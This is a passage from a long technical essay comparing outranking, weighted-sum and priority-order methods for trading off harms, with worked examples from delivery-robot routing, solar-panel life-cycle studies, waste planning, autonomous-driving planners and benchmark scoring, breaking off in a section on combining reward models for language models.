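| People recorded | 10 | 50 | A, by 40 | 0.75 |

The preference for A over B is (1 + 0.75)/4 = 0.4375, and for B over A it is (0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.375. A ranks higher, with a net flow of 0.0625.

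The preference score levels off at a maximum, so B's lead of 4 injuries counts no more than a lead of 3 would. This limits compensation, because a very large advantage on one harm can't outweigh all the others. But a route that was clearly better on time, energy and privacy could injure a thousand people per million trips and still win, by 0.75 to 0.25.

### Concordance and veto in ELECTRE III

ELECTRE III guards against that result with a *veto threshold*, a difference on one harm so large that it blocks an outranking whatever the other harms say. Figueira, Greco and Roy (2019), in *ELECTRE-Score*, set out the standard formulas, which are given here for harms, where lower readings are better. To test the claim that a is at least as good as b, let e be the amount by which a is worse on a given harm. The support from that harm is

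- 1, if e ≤ q
- (p − e) / (p − q), if q < e < p
- 0, if e ≥ p.

The weighted sum of these numbers is the concordance, c(a, b). Each harm can also object. With a veto threshold v, its discordance is

- 0, if e ≤ p
- (e − p) / (v − p), if p < e < v
- 1, if e ≥ v.

The credibility of the claim starts at c. For every harm whose discordance d is greater than c, the analyst multiplies the credibility by (1 − d)/(1 − c). A discordance of c or less therefore has no effect, a higher one lowers the credibility, and a full veto (d = 1) reduces it to zero. If the credibility reaches a chosen cut-off, a outranks b.

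The claim that A is at least as good as B gets full support from time and people recorded, half from energy and none from injuries, so its concordance is 2.5/4 = 0.625. The reverse claim gets full support from energy and injuries, a quarter from people recorded and none from time, so its concordance is 2.25/4 = 0.5625. The result depends on the cut-off and on whether the operator sets a veto at a difference of 4 injuries per million trips.

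| Cut-off | Veto on injuries | Credibility, A over B | Credibility, B over A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | None | 0.625 | 0.5625 | A wins |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0 | 0.5625 | Incomparable |
| 0.55 | 4 | 0 | 0.5625 | B wins |
| 0.55 | None | 0.625 | 0.5625 | Indifferent |

Two options are indifferent when each outranks the other, and incomparable when neither does. The same readings and weights thus produce every verdict the method can give. Small changes to the veto threshold can also change the result. A threshold of 5 injuries would have no effect, but one of 4.5 would lower A's credibility to 0.556 and end A's lead at the 0.6 cut-off.

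When there are more than two options, ELECTRE III ranks them using the credibilities of all the pairs, sorting once from the top down and once from the bottom up.

### A thousand sets of weights

Prado's team gave every harm the same weight in the 2017 study described in the last section. In *Sensitivity to weighting in life cycle impact assessment (LCIA)*, Prado, Cinelli and colleagues (2019) asked whether other weights would change the outcome, and whether outranking would be more sensitive to them.

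They compared five kinds of rooftop solar panel. Four were made from silicon (single-crystal, multicrystalline, ribbon and amorphous), and the fifth from a thin film of cadmium telluride. They calculated the harms per megajoule of electricity with two methods from the earlier study, CML (10 kinds of harm) and ReCiPe (17 kinds). Then they ranked the panels 1,000 times by a weighted sum of the harms, each divided by its European or world total, and 1,000 times by PROMETHEE II. In PROMETHEE II, each harm's preference threshold was the average standard deviation of the five panels' results, and its indifference threshold was half that.

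Every run used a new set of random weights. Prado and Heijungs (2018), in *Implementation of stochastic multi attribute analysis (SMAA) in comparative environmental assessments*, describe the procedure. The computer draws a share of the total for the first harm, then a share of the remainder for the next, and so on, in such a way that every combination of weights is equally likely. With n harms, the chance that a given harm has a weight below t is

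1 − (1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹.

An option's rank acceptability for a given place is the proportion of runs in which it takes that place. The table lists the panels in the order Prado and colleagues report, with each panel's rank acceptability for its place.

| Place | CML, world totals | CML, outranking | ReCiPe, world totals | ReCiPe, outranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ribbon, 79% | Cadmium telluride, 65% | Amorphous, 98% | Cadmium telluride, 62% |
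| 2 | Single-crystal, 81% | Amorphous, 44% | Ribbon, 96% | Amorphous, 51% |
| 3 | Multicrystalline, 87% | Ribbon, 36% | Multicrystalline, 95% | Ribbon, 43% |
| 4 | Cadmium telluride, 87% | Multicrystalline, 35% | Single-crystal, 81% | Multicrystalline, 40% |
| 5 | Amorphous, 98% | Single-crystal, 55% | Cadmium telluride, 81% | Single-crystal, 59% |

With world totals, the weights hardly affected the ranking. Amorphous silicon came last in 98 per cent of runs under CML and first in 98 per cent under ReCiPe, so its place depended almost entirely on which of these two established methods was used to measure harm. European totals gave the same order as world totals under CML, with probabilities from 62 to 94 per cent, but swapped the last two panels under ReCiPe. Outranking produced the same order under both methods, but no probability was above about two-thirds.

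Marine ecotoxicity explains the CML result. Amorphous silicon did better than ribbon silicon on seven of the ten harms, about the same on two, and worse only on marine ecotoxicity. Under ReCiPe, freshwater and marine ecotoxicity dominated the result in the same way.

Dividing by reference totals can leave some scores a hundred times larger than others, and few sets of weights can offset a gap of that size. Suppose panel X is worse than panel Y by 100 units on one harm and better by 1 unit on each of nine others. Under a weighted sum, X wins only if the weight w on the first harm satisfies 100w < 1 − w, or w below about 1 per cent. By the formula above, random weights fall that low in only 9 per cent of runs. If PROMETHEE counts all ten gaps as full preferences, X wins whenever w is below 50 per cent, as it is in 99.8 per cent of runs. Which method gives the better result depends on whether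 the large gap represents real damage or an incomplete reference total.

### Is the new ranking better?

Prado and colleagues consider the outranking result more defensible because cadmium telluride has lower impacts on most harms. This argument is partly circular, because PROMETHEE largely counts the harms on which an option does better and so tends to favor an option that does better on most of them. The stronger evidence against the weighted sum is that the harms that decided its result had some of the largest uncertainties, and that reference totals for toxicity have known gaps.

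They also argue that a method which barely responds to weights is unsuitable for decision support. That is too general, since a panel that was worse on every harm should lose whatever the weights. Some of the variation under outranking also comes from the panels' impacts, because each run drew new values for them as well as for the weights. If two panels' impacts were independent and had the same normal distribution, PROMETHEE would still assign a full preference to one of them in about 48 per cent of runs, since the threshold is only one standard deviation. Repeating the runs with fixed impacts would have isolated the effect of the weights.

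The study did not test a weighted sum with well-chosen anchors either. The robot's routes suggest that such a sum can be as sensitive to weights as PROMETHEE. A beats B under 50 per cent of all possible weights with the first section's original fixed anchors, and under 56 per cent with PROMETHEE. The insensitivity in the solar study probably comes more from the reference totals than from adding up scores, although Prado and colleagues cite work that found weights masked in the same way when analysts took the anchors from the options.

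Treating all weights as equally likely favors harms that the list splits into several entries. Each entry gets the same weight on average, so dividing ecotoxicity into freshwater, marine and land gives it three times the average weight of climate change.

The choice of method matters less when one option is clearly better. In an earlier study, *Stochastic multi-attribute analysis (SMAA) as an interpretation method for comparative life-cycle assessment*, Prado-Lopez, Seager and colleagues (2014) compared laundry detergents using three methods. Liquid beat powder under all three, although the trade-offs between harms differed by method.

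### A waste plan for Oulu

Finnish municipalities used outranking for real decisions in the 1990s. In 1993, analysts applied ELECTRE III to the choice of a waste system for the Oulu region. *Choosing a solid waste management system using multicriteria decision analysis* (1997) reports that they recommended combining intermediate landfilling, composting and burning fuel made from refuse. This would use up the region's existing landfill capacity and recover energy from its waste. Decision makers commented favourably on the method and were satisfied with the recommendation, and the scheme was due to start in 1995. This account comes from the people who applied the method, and the decision makers' satisfaction does not show that another method would have led to a worse choice.

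Weights remained a political matter. In a similar decision in the Uusimaa region, a supervision group chose the criteria, and the managers of environmental and technical affairs in each municipality set the weights (Hokkanen, Rossi and colleagues, *The choice of a solid waste management system using the Electre II*).

A weighted sum might often have given similar results. In *ELECTRE III and IV Decision Aids in an Environmental Problem*, Hokkanen and Salminen (1997) examined two Finnish waste decisions and some randomly generated problems. They found that outranking results generally did not differ substantially from those of ordinary value functions, though they thought outranking suited the imprecise data. In *Comparing multicriteria methods in the context of environmental problems*, Salminen, Hokkanen and Lahdelma (1998) compared outranking with SMART, a form of weighted sum, on four real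 problems. With linear value functions, SMART gave results close to PROMETHEE's and in many cases to ELECTRE III's. This is further evidence that reference totals caused most of the disagreement over solar panels.

However, Salminen and colleagues warn that the best options in a particular problem may differ greatly between methods. They recommend using several methods where possible, and ELECTRE III otherwise. Using several shows whether a recommendation depends on the method, but if it does, someone still has to decide which method to follow.

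### Thresholds are anchors too

One attraction of outranking is that it seems to avoid anchors. Prado and colleagues write that ordinary importance weights suit it, whatever scale each harm is measured on. But the thresholds do the same work as anchors. Between q and p, each extra native unit changes the support for an option by

w / (p − q),

which has the same form as the price of a native unit in the first section. With the robot's thresholds, one injury per million trips counts as much as 4 minutes. Raising the preference threshold for injuries from 3 to 5 would cut that to 2 minutes. A weight in outranking is therefore the value of a full preference on one harm compared with a full preference on another, and it makes sense only if the person choosing it knows the thresholds.

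Small changes to the thresholds can also change the result. With the cut-off at 0.6 and the injury veto at 4, the two routes are incomparable. Raising the preference threshold for time from 10 to 12 minutes lifts the concordance of B over A from 0.5625 to 0.6125, which is above the cut-off, so B ranks above A.

Defenders of thresholds usually say that they represent something more modest than anchors do. According to Figueira and colleagues, thresholds mainly allow for imperfect knowledge of the data and do not model preferences. Deriving thresholds from the spread of the data, as in the solar study, also avoids questions that nobody can answer, such as Prado and Heijungs's example of how much acidification a load of laundry should be allowed to cause.

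But a threshold based on uncertainty measures how sure the analyst is that two options differ, which is a poor guide to how much the difference matters. If better research cut the standard deviation for one harm to a hundredth of its old value, differences that used to be negligible would become full preferences, although they would do no more damage than before. Worse data make differences count for less. In an invented example with three options, Prado and Heijungs doubled the standard deviations for one harm. The leading option did relatively badly on that harm, yet its probability of coming first rose from 46 to 49 per cent. Such thresholds therefore work like the robustness factors in the Environmental Footprint.

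Thresholds have one advantage over reference totals. A wrong threshold can only move a preference score between 0 and 1, whereas a gap in a reference total can multiply a score by a hundred.

### Cycles and rank reversals

Comparing options in pairs can also produce a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. Here are three more invented routes, with equal weights on three harms and the same thresholds as before.

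| Route | Minutes | Injuries per million trips | People recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 6 | 140 |
| Y | 25 | 10 | 20 |
| Z | 40 | 2 | 80 |

X is better than Y on time and injuries, Y is better than Z on time and people recorded, and Z is better than X on injuries and people recorded. Every difference exceeds the preference threshold, so each of these claims has a concordance of two-thirds and passes a cut-off of 0.6. The claims form a cycle, so the operator has no best route. A weighted sum can't produce a cycle, because it gives each route one number.

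A higher cut-off would remove this cycle, but with four harms and four routes, a similar cycle can have three-quarters of the weight behind every step. Vetoes can also remove a cycle. In the example, each winner is worse than the loser on the remaining harm by 30 minutes, 8 injuries or 120 people, so vetoes at 25 minutes, 7 injuries and 100 people would block all three claims and leave the routes incomparable. Figueira and colleagues, who include ELECTRE's founder, concede that such breaks in logical order may be quite frequent.

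PROMETHEE II avoids cycles by adding up each option's wins and losses, which gives all three routes a net flow of zero. Its disadvantage is that an option's net flow depends on which other options are in the list, as the robot's four original routes illustrate.

| Routes compared | Net flow of A | Net flow of B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | **0.063** | −0.063 |
| A, B and C | 0.344 | **0.406** |
| A, B, C and D | **1.156** | 1.094 |

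A beats B when they are the only two routes. Adding C puts B ahead, because B beats C by a wider margin than A does. Adding D, which no sensible operator would use, puts A ahead again. Local scaling caused the same kind of rank reversal in the first section.

Prado and Heijungs advise analysts to remove any option that another beats on every harm. This would exclude D, but not C, which is quicker than B and causes fewer injuries than A. PROMETHEE I, a more cautious version, compares wins and losses separately. With A, B and C in the list, B has larger totals of both wins and losses than A, so A and B are incomparable under PROMETHEE I.

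ELECTRE's result for a pair of options doesn't depend on the other options, but its final ranking can. Wang and Triantaphyllou (2006) examine this problem in ELECTRE II and III in *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods*. No refinement can remove it completely, because pairwise results can form a cycle: X outranks Y, Y outranks Z, and Z outranks X. Any strict ranking of the three must then contradict at least one of those results. If the analyst deletes the option outside the contradicted pair and ranks the remaining two by their pairwise result, their order reverses. The only ways to avoid such reversals are to stop following pairwise results or to accept that some options have no order.

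### Scores from reference profiles

Outranking normally compares options without scoring them. Figueira and colleagues designed Electre-Score to add a score, where higher is better. The decision maker describes several imaginary options, called reference profiles, and sorts them into levels from worst to best. Electre-Score then compares each real option with these profiles. The highest level that the option beats sets the lower limit of its score, and the lowest level that beats the option sets the upper limit.

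The levels get their scores from a deck of cards. The decision maker places blank cards between neighbouring levels, using more cards for a bigger difference in quality. In an example about where to build a hotel, there are seven levels, with 1, 2, 0, 1, 0 and 2 cards between them. Each gap is one unit larger than its number of cards, so the gaps add up to 12 units. If the worst level scores 0 and the best 100, a unit is worth 8.33 points, and the levels score 0, 16.7, 41.7, 50, 66.7, 75 and 100. (The article prints different scores for four of the levels, which do not follow from its cards.)

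One site would cost €13 million to build on and €3 million a year to run, and is average for recruitment, image and access. It ranks above the third level and below the sixth, so its score lies between 41.7 and 75. Two other sites score between 50 and 75, and the last two between 41.7 and 66.7. All five ranges include 50 to 66.7, so the scores don't show that any site is better than another.

Electre-Score is a form of fixed scaling that uses whole options as anchors instead of single readings. Adding a sixth site can't change the ranges of the other five. If the profiles meet certain conditions, adding or removing a profile moves each limit of a range by at most one level. A public body could publish the profiles and their scores as authorised anchors. Officials might find it easier to agree on a description of a tolerable hotel site than on a weight for its image. But the profiles and the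 cards are value judgements, and the comparisons still need weights, thresholds and a cut-off.

Figueira and colleagues also acknowledge that methods based on value functions do better than outranking when all the criteria are quantitative, the data are reliable and the decision maker accepts full compensation.

### Is "incomparable" a useful answer?

With a weighted sum, either one of two options scores higher or they are equal. Philosophers doubt that values always work this way. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls two options incommensurable when neither is better but they are not equal. The standard example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis with the Free French and staying home with his elderly mother.

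The usual test for incommensurability is to improve one option slightly. If the student's two options were equal, a slightly greater contribution to the war would make fighting the better option. If it doesn't, the options weren't equal.

ELECTRE's verdicts on the robot's routes don't match the philosophical categories when we apply the test. Suppose route A becomes a minute quicker. With a cut-off of 0.6 and the veto, A and B stay incomparable, as the test would predict. With a cut-off of 0.55 and no veto, they stay indifferent, although the improvement should have put A ahead if they had been equal. This happens because "indifferent" in ELECTRE means only that the case for each route passes the cut-off.

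In Wang's view, the student's choice would stay hard even if he could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare, though a minority of philosophers hold that hard choices are hard only because people lack knowledge. In ELECTRE, however, options can also be incomparable because of poor data. The robot's two routes may be incomparable merely because nobody has measured the injury rates well. If a better estimate put the difference at 2 injuries per million trips instead of 4, the veto would no longer apply and A would win. If the difference stayed at 4, the operator would have to decide how much those injuries matter.

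One objection to this answer is that the robot has to take some route, so if its software can't rank A and B, the outcome depends on whichever tie-break a programmer happened to write. The verdict also depends on the settings as well as the routes, since it disappears when the cut-off falls from 0.6 to 0.55.

Still, it gives the operator information that a total would leave out. The first section's totals don't show that B's narrow win under fixed anchors depends on weighing 10 minutes and 40 recordings against 4 injuries. ELECTRE is also more selective than a list of every option that no other option beats on all harms. Wang notes that such a list would include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

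The answer is useful mainly if someone can act on it. Wang says that picking at random is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but seems wrong for the student. Like the philosopher Ruth Chang, Wang thinks people can often deliberate until they form a preference, even without new facts. Officials in Oulu had time to do that, but a robot at a junction does not, so its operator has to deliberate in advance. A veto alone won't settle the choice, because it rejects the claim that A is at least as good as B but leaves the credibility of the case for B at 0.5625. An operator who believes that 4 more injuries per million trips should rule out A needs a further rule that sends the robot along B.

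## Injury risk, delay and comfort in driving software

An operator who thinks that 6 injuries per million trips should rule out a route can set this as a *hard limit* in the robot's software. The software discards every route that breaks the limit and ranks the rest on *soft objectives*, quantities it may trade against each other. Unlike a veto threshold, a hard limit tests each route independently of the others.

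Planning software for automated cars continually makes this kind of choice. It generates many possible paths for the next few seconds, scores them, follows the best one briefly and starts again. Two published designs combine hard limits with soft objectives in different ways. One is a planner that estimates the risk of injury to everyone near the car, and the other is a benchmark that simulates a path and checks it for faults.

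### From impact speed to injury risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, define the risk of a collision as

R = p × H,

where p is its probability and H the harm it would do, from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain that is, which gives p. H is based on the probability that the crash causes a serious injury or worse.

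The harm depends on how abruptly the impact changes a person's speed. If parties A and B have masses m_A and m_B and speeds v_A and v_B, and α is the angle between their directions, A's speed changes by

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α).

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 36 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian. The pedestrian's speed changes by 34 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h.

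A logistic curve then turns the change in speed into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash records, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The term c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. The harms below are based on invented coefficients (c₀ = 5, c₁ = 0.1 per km/h and c_area = 0).

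| Change in speed, km/h | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

An extra 10 km/h adds 0.07 to the harm at the low end, 0.23 in the middle and 0.03 at the top.

The curve flattens at the top because H counts a death and a serious injury the same. Geisslinger and colleagues chose this to avoid deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But it means that braking from 90 km/h to 80 before an unavoidable crash barely lowers H, even though the slower crash may be easier to survive. British transport appraisal, by contrast, counts a death as nine serious injuries.

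The probabilities of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent, so the planner uses the highest value of p × H along the path. If the peak risk is equal, driving beside a swaying lorry for four seconds therefore counts the same as passing it in one second.

### Sharing risk between people

The planner adds up costs for risk, mobility and comfort. The risk cost has four parts: the average risk to all road users, the average difference in risk between pairs of them, the worst harm anyone could suffer, and a discount for people who create the danger themselves, for example by breaking traffic rules.

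In this invented example, a car can overtake a cyclist closely or swing wide towards an oncoming driver. Risks are per 10,000 manoeuvres, and the average risk and the inequality in risk have equal weight.

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average | Inequality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Wide | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.3 | 1.3 | **5.7** |

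A planner that minimised only the risk to its own occupants would pass close, and so would one that minimised only the average risk. The inequality term makes the wide path score better, even though its total risk is slightly higher.

However, the same term can favour a path that endangers people without helping anyone, which philosophers call levelling down. A path with a risk of 10 for all three people also has a sum of 10.0, so it ties with the close path. If only the passenger and the cyclist are present, risks of 1 and 10 give a sum of 5.5 + 9 = 14.5, while risks of 10 and 10 give only 10, so the planner would prefer the second pair. Giving the average more than twice the weight of the inequality term would prevent levelling down, but Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight in their simulations.

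Dividing by the number of road users also makes each person's risk count for less when more people are present. A cyclist's risk of 10 adds 5 to the average when two people are present and 0.5 when twenty are, while the penalty for delay stays the same. The planner would therefore put the cyclist at more risk on a crowded street to save the same amount of time.

(The printed formula for the responsibility discount omits this division. Taken literally, it would reward the planner for endangering a person with a responsibility of 0.2 when ten people are present. Geisslinger and colleagues say the discount should never have this effect, so the omission is presumably a slip.)

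### A limit that gives way

Before it compares costs, the planner checks each path against a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a group of cyclists exceeds the limit and staying behind them does not, the car stays behind, however much time it loses. For the car itself, the planner combines the risks from different collisions as

1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…,

so risks of 1 and 2 per cent make 2.98 per cent.

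The planner allows a path that exceeds the limit only when every path does, because the car must still do something. It sorts paths into four levels of validity and chooses from the highest level available. If no path is fully valid, it ignores mobility and comfort and minimises the risk cost alone.

Geisslinger and colleagues want society to decide the value of the limit. They suggest the current safety of human drivers as a first indication, but expect the public to demand considerably more safety from automated cars. The value matters most for paths with a risk close to it. With a limit of 10 per 10,000, the software can choose a path with a risk of 9.9 per 10,000 because it is faster, but it can't choose one with a risk of 10.1 for its speed while a valid path exists.

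The ethical planner was tested in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios against a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical and selfish planners both produced lower risks than the standard one. The ethical planner put pedestrians and cyclists at much lower risk than the selfish one did, with a smaller increase in risk to the car.

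These results partly follow from the design, because a planner that minimises modelled risk should do well when the same model is used to measure its risk. Harm from simulated accidents is a better test, and on that test the ethical and selfish planners did about equally well for people outside the car. Accidents were few, so this doesn't show that the ethical planner fails to protect those people. The other road users never reacted to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility discount out of the test.

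### The NAVSIM score

NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded city driving, asks a planner for a four-second path and simulates the car following it while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score in *NAVSIM* (2024), where higher is better, is

score = NC × DAC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2C) / 12.

- **NC, collisions:** 0 for an at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 for one with a static object, and otherwise 1.
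- **DAC, drivable area:** 0 if the car leaves the road, otherwise 1.
- **EP, progress:** the distance covered along the route as a share of what a rule-based reference planner could safely cover, up to 1.
- **TTC, time margin:** 0 if the car at any point comes too close in time to a collision, assuming it keeps its speed and heading, otherwise 1.
- **C, comfort:** 0 if the car accelerates, brakes or jerks too sharply, otherwise 1.

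Suppose a car swerves around a parked van. It covers 24 metres where the reference planner could cover 30, and it keeps its time margin but brakes too sharply. Its score is (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 0)/12 = 0.75. Clipping a traffic cone as well would halve the score to 0.375, and hitting a cyclist would reduce it to 0.

Under these weights, failing on comfort lowers the score as much as losing 12 of the 30 metres, and failing on time margin lowers it as much as losing all 30. A car that smoothly covers the full distance but fails on time margin therefore scores 0.58, the same as a car that never moves.

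The reference planner affects the score only by setting the upper anchor for progress, as *FlowR2A* (2026) explains. If a better version could cover 40 metres, the score for the path around the van would drop from 0.75 to 0.67. *NAVSIM* defends the weights by noting that the top three entries in its 2024 competition kept their places under equal weights. This is limited evidence, because it concerns only three entries in a competition with 143 teams and the test left the penalties unchanged.

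NAVSIM gives a score of 0 for hitting a cyclist at either 5 km/h or 50 km/h, so it doesn't reward slowing down before an unavoidable crash. Scoring with the curve that relates impact speed to injury does reward it, but requires injury estimates that NAVSIM doesn't need.

*S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting averages for a whole dataset into the formula. For a baseline that keeps its speed and heading constant, those averages would give a score of 17.9 out of 100, but the actual score is 20.6. The two differ because faults tend to occur in the same scenes, and a second fault can't lower a score that is already zero.

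### When the human driver made the same mistake

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark, which adds penalties for driving in the wrong direction and running red lights. The weighted average now includes lane keeping and two measures of comfort, each with a weight of 2, so the weights add up to 16.

The new version also does not penalize the car for any fault that the recorded human driver committed in the same scene. A car might cross far enough into the oncoming lane to score 0 for direction and lane keeping, and brake sharply enough to fail one of the two comfort tests.

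| Version | Recorded human driver | Score for the same path |
|---|---|---|
| First | Makes no difference | 0.75 |
| Second | Stayed in lane | 0 |
| Second | Also crossed the line | 0.81 |

In the last row, direction and lane keeping both count as passed, so the score is (4 + 5 + 2 + 0 + 2)/16. The human driver's behaviour has become an anchor because it determines which faults count in each scene.

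There are good reasons for this filter. A driver may have to cross the line to pass an obstacle, and errors in the map can make good driving look bad. But it excuses a type of fault throughout the scene, so a car that crossed the line for no reason after passing the van would also be excused. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures, because humans do not always drive safely.

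Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* that the filter applied in 12,576 of 103,288 training scenes, or 12 per cent. It excused lane-keeping faults in 9,982 scenes, traffic-light faults in 2,156 and collisions in 10.

They also examined software that learns from the scores of 16,384 candidate paths per scene. In the median scene excused for lane keeping, 14,391 of those paths had failed before the filter marked them all as passes. The software learned less about lane keeping from these scenes. Given one path that kept to its lane and one that didn't, it typically ranked the first higher 71 per cent of the time in excused test scenes, compared with 98 per cent in similar scenes without an excuse. Some further training on the original, unfiltered results improved lane keeping by 2.5 to 3.5 points in excused scenes, but made successive plans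 less consistent. The overall score did not clearly change.

The filter can also magnify a technical error. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner that drives straight ahead and receives no information about other traffic. It scored 79.6, while a replay of the human driver's own path scored 74.0. A faulty speed calculation had sent the simulated cars kilometres off the road. The same calculation made the human appear to leave the road, so the filter excused leaving the road in nearly every case. When the researchers bypassed the calculation, the planner scored 13.3 and the human 88.9. In a smaller test, repairing the calculation restored the expected order with the filter still on, so the filter was not the source of the error.

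### Comparing versions of the benchmark

*Driving on Registers* (2026) reports that its planner, DrivoR, scored 94.6 on the first version, where the human score was 94.8. On the second version's leaderboard, as of March 2026, DrivoR scored 54.5. The highest score was 56.6, from a rule-based planner given perfect information about its surroundings.

DrivoR scores lower on the second version of the benchmark because that version uses harder scenes and more tests, and adds a second stage in which the planner starts from slightly different positions, shown in artificial images. The benchmark multiplies the scores from the two stages, so a planner that scores 0.74 in each gets 0.55 overall.

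Scores can also differ within the second version. In September 2025, its developers corrected the filter so that the code recalculates the total after excusing faults. *WA-JEPA* (2026) uses separate score names to mark this difference. Cao and colleagues discourage researchers from reporting scores on unofficial sets of scenes, since even a newer version of a software library can change the scores. When Guo and colleagues regenerated the training scores on a newer Intel processor, none of the 4,992 scenes fully matched the published scores. An anchor version for this benchmark therefore has to record the software and hardware as well as the formula.

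Cao and colleagues tested their scoring rule against full simulations in which the planner reacts continuously. Across 83 planners, the correlation was 0.89 with two stages and 0.83 with one. Multiplying the stage scores also worked better than averaging them. But the full simulation's score has much the same structure as NAVSIM's, which makes agreement more likely. The test also left out lane keeping, where the filter excuses faults most often. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the scores predict performance on real roads.

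### Strict priority orders

A strict priority order compares options on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break ties. Geisslinger and colleagues cite an earlier car controller that uses such an order. A strict order needs no weights, and no gain in comfort or speed can make up for breaking a more important rule.

The drawback of ranking rules in strict order is that a tiny improvement on the first rule outweighs any loss on the others. For example, if avoiding injuries ranks above avoiding delay, a delivery robot with two routes must take the one with the lower injury risk, even if it is only slightly safer and much slower.

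| Route | Minutes | Injuries per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 2.00 |
| Slow | 25 | 1.99 |

The robot must take the slow route. Over a million trips, this adds 20 million minutes, or 38 years, of travel and prevents a hundredth of an injury, which amounts to 3,800 years of delay per injury prevented. Under the fixed anchors in the first section, with injuries from 0 to 10, the same cut in risk would justify a delay of 1.8 seconds per trip. Both routes would meet a hard limit of 5 injuries, and the soft objectives would then favour the fast one.

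Treating small differences in injury risk as ties stops them from outweighing delay, but it can produce a cycle like those in outranking. For example, three routes might have 2.00, 2.08 and 2.16 injuries per million trips and take 15, 10 and 5 minutes. If differences of up to 0.1 injuries count as ties, the 10-minute route beats the 15-minute one on time, and the 5-minute route beats the 10-minute one the same way, but the 15-minute route beats the 5-minute one on injuries. Sorting risks into fixed bands, such as 2.0 to 2.1, removes the cycle. However, it puts 2.099 and 2.101 in different bands, so a difference of 0.002 can again outweigh any delay.

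NAVSIM's penalties largely avoid this problem because they take only two or three values. Most reasonable paths cause no collision in the simulation, so they tie, and the choice between them depends on progress, time margin and comfort. A planner on a real road has to work with probabilities, and almost every path has a slightly different chance of a collision. Ties are therefore rare, so under a strict order the first rule would determine nearly every choice.

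### One trip or a whole fleet

The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) that the right attitude to risk depends on whose decision the car is making. In her example, a car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. Staying in lane has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person. Changing lanes has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car.

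The expected number of deaths is 0.002 for changing lanes and 0.003 for staying in lane. But Thoma thinks many drivers would stay in lane, even after reflection, to rule out killing two people, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. A planner could reproduce their choice by counting two deaths as more than three times as bad as one.

A manufacturer or regulator decides for many cars at once. Over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. If the situations are independent, the chance that changing lanes would kill more people overall is only about 1 in 10,000, so avoiding lane changes out of caution looks unreasonable. A curve for deaths that suits a driver on one trip can therefore be a poor choice for the fleet.

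Geisslinger and colleagues' planner uses both approaches. Its average multiplies harm by probability, as in Thoma's fleet perspective, while its worst-harm term depends only on the size of the harm. Suppose one path has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash with a harm of 0.9, and another has a 1 in 100 chance of a crash with a harm of 0.3. The second path scores better on the worst-harm term. Over a million such choices, it would cause about 3,000 serious injuries, compared with about 900 for the first.

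The weights on these terms determine how cautious the car is, and Geisslinger and colleagues plan to study users' preferences to help set them. People who imagine themselves on a single trip may well choose different weights from a regulator who looks at yearly casualties. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between different road users' perspectives when minimising risk, but someone still has to choose which perspective it uses.

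Thoma sees drawbacks both in letting users set the software's level of caution and in setting it centrally. User control respects reasonable disagreement but will almost certainly lead to more deaths overall. Central control avoids those deaths, but it gives companies or governments power over choices that drivers used to make, and owners may have to live with the results of decisions they would have rejected.

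Her argument for the fleet perspective also assumes that the probabilities are right. Cars with the same software share its errors, so these do not average out with repetition. If the true chance of a fatal crash when changing lanes were 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1, the policy would kill about 400 people instead of 200, which is more than staying in lane would kill. Even a regulator who is not averse to risk therefore has a reason for caution, because one wrong estimate would affect every car in the fleet.

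## Bounded reward curves in training language models

A car's planner scores its options on the road, but a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, has its answers scored during training. The model writes several answers to a prompt, other programs give each answer one or more numerical rewards, and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. In this section, a harm therefore appears as a low reward.

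Developers often want answers that are both helpful and harmless, and use a separate reward for each quality. One reward may run from −3 to 3 while the other is either 0 or 1, and nothing fixes how many points of one are worth a point of the other. Developers usually take a weighted sum of the raw rewards. A high reward for one quality can then fully offset a low reward for the other, so a very helpful answer can earn a high total despite being dangerous.

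### Deriving the curve

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the straight line with a bounded curve. They start from reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Such a model gives each answer a reward r, and the difference between two rewards predicts the choice:

P(people prefer a to b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

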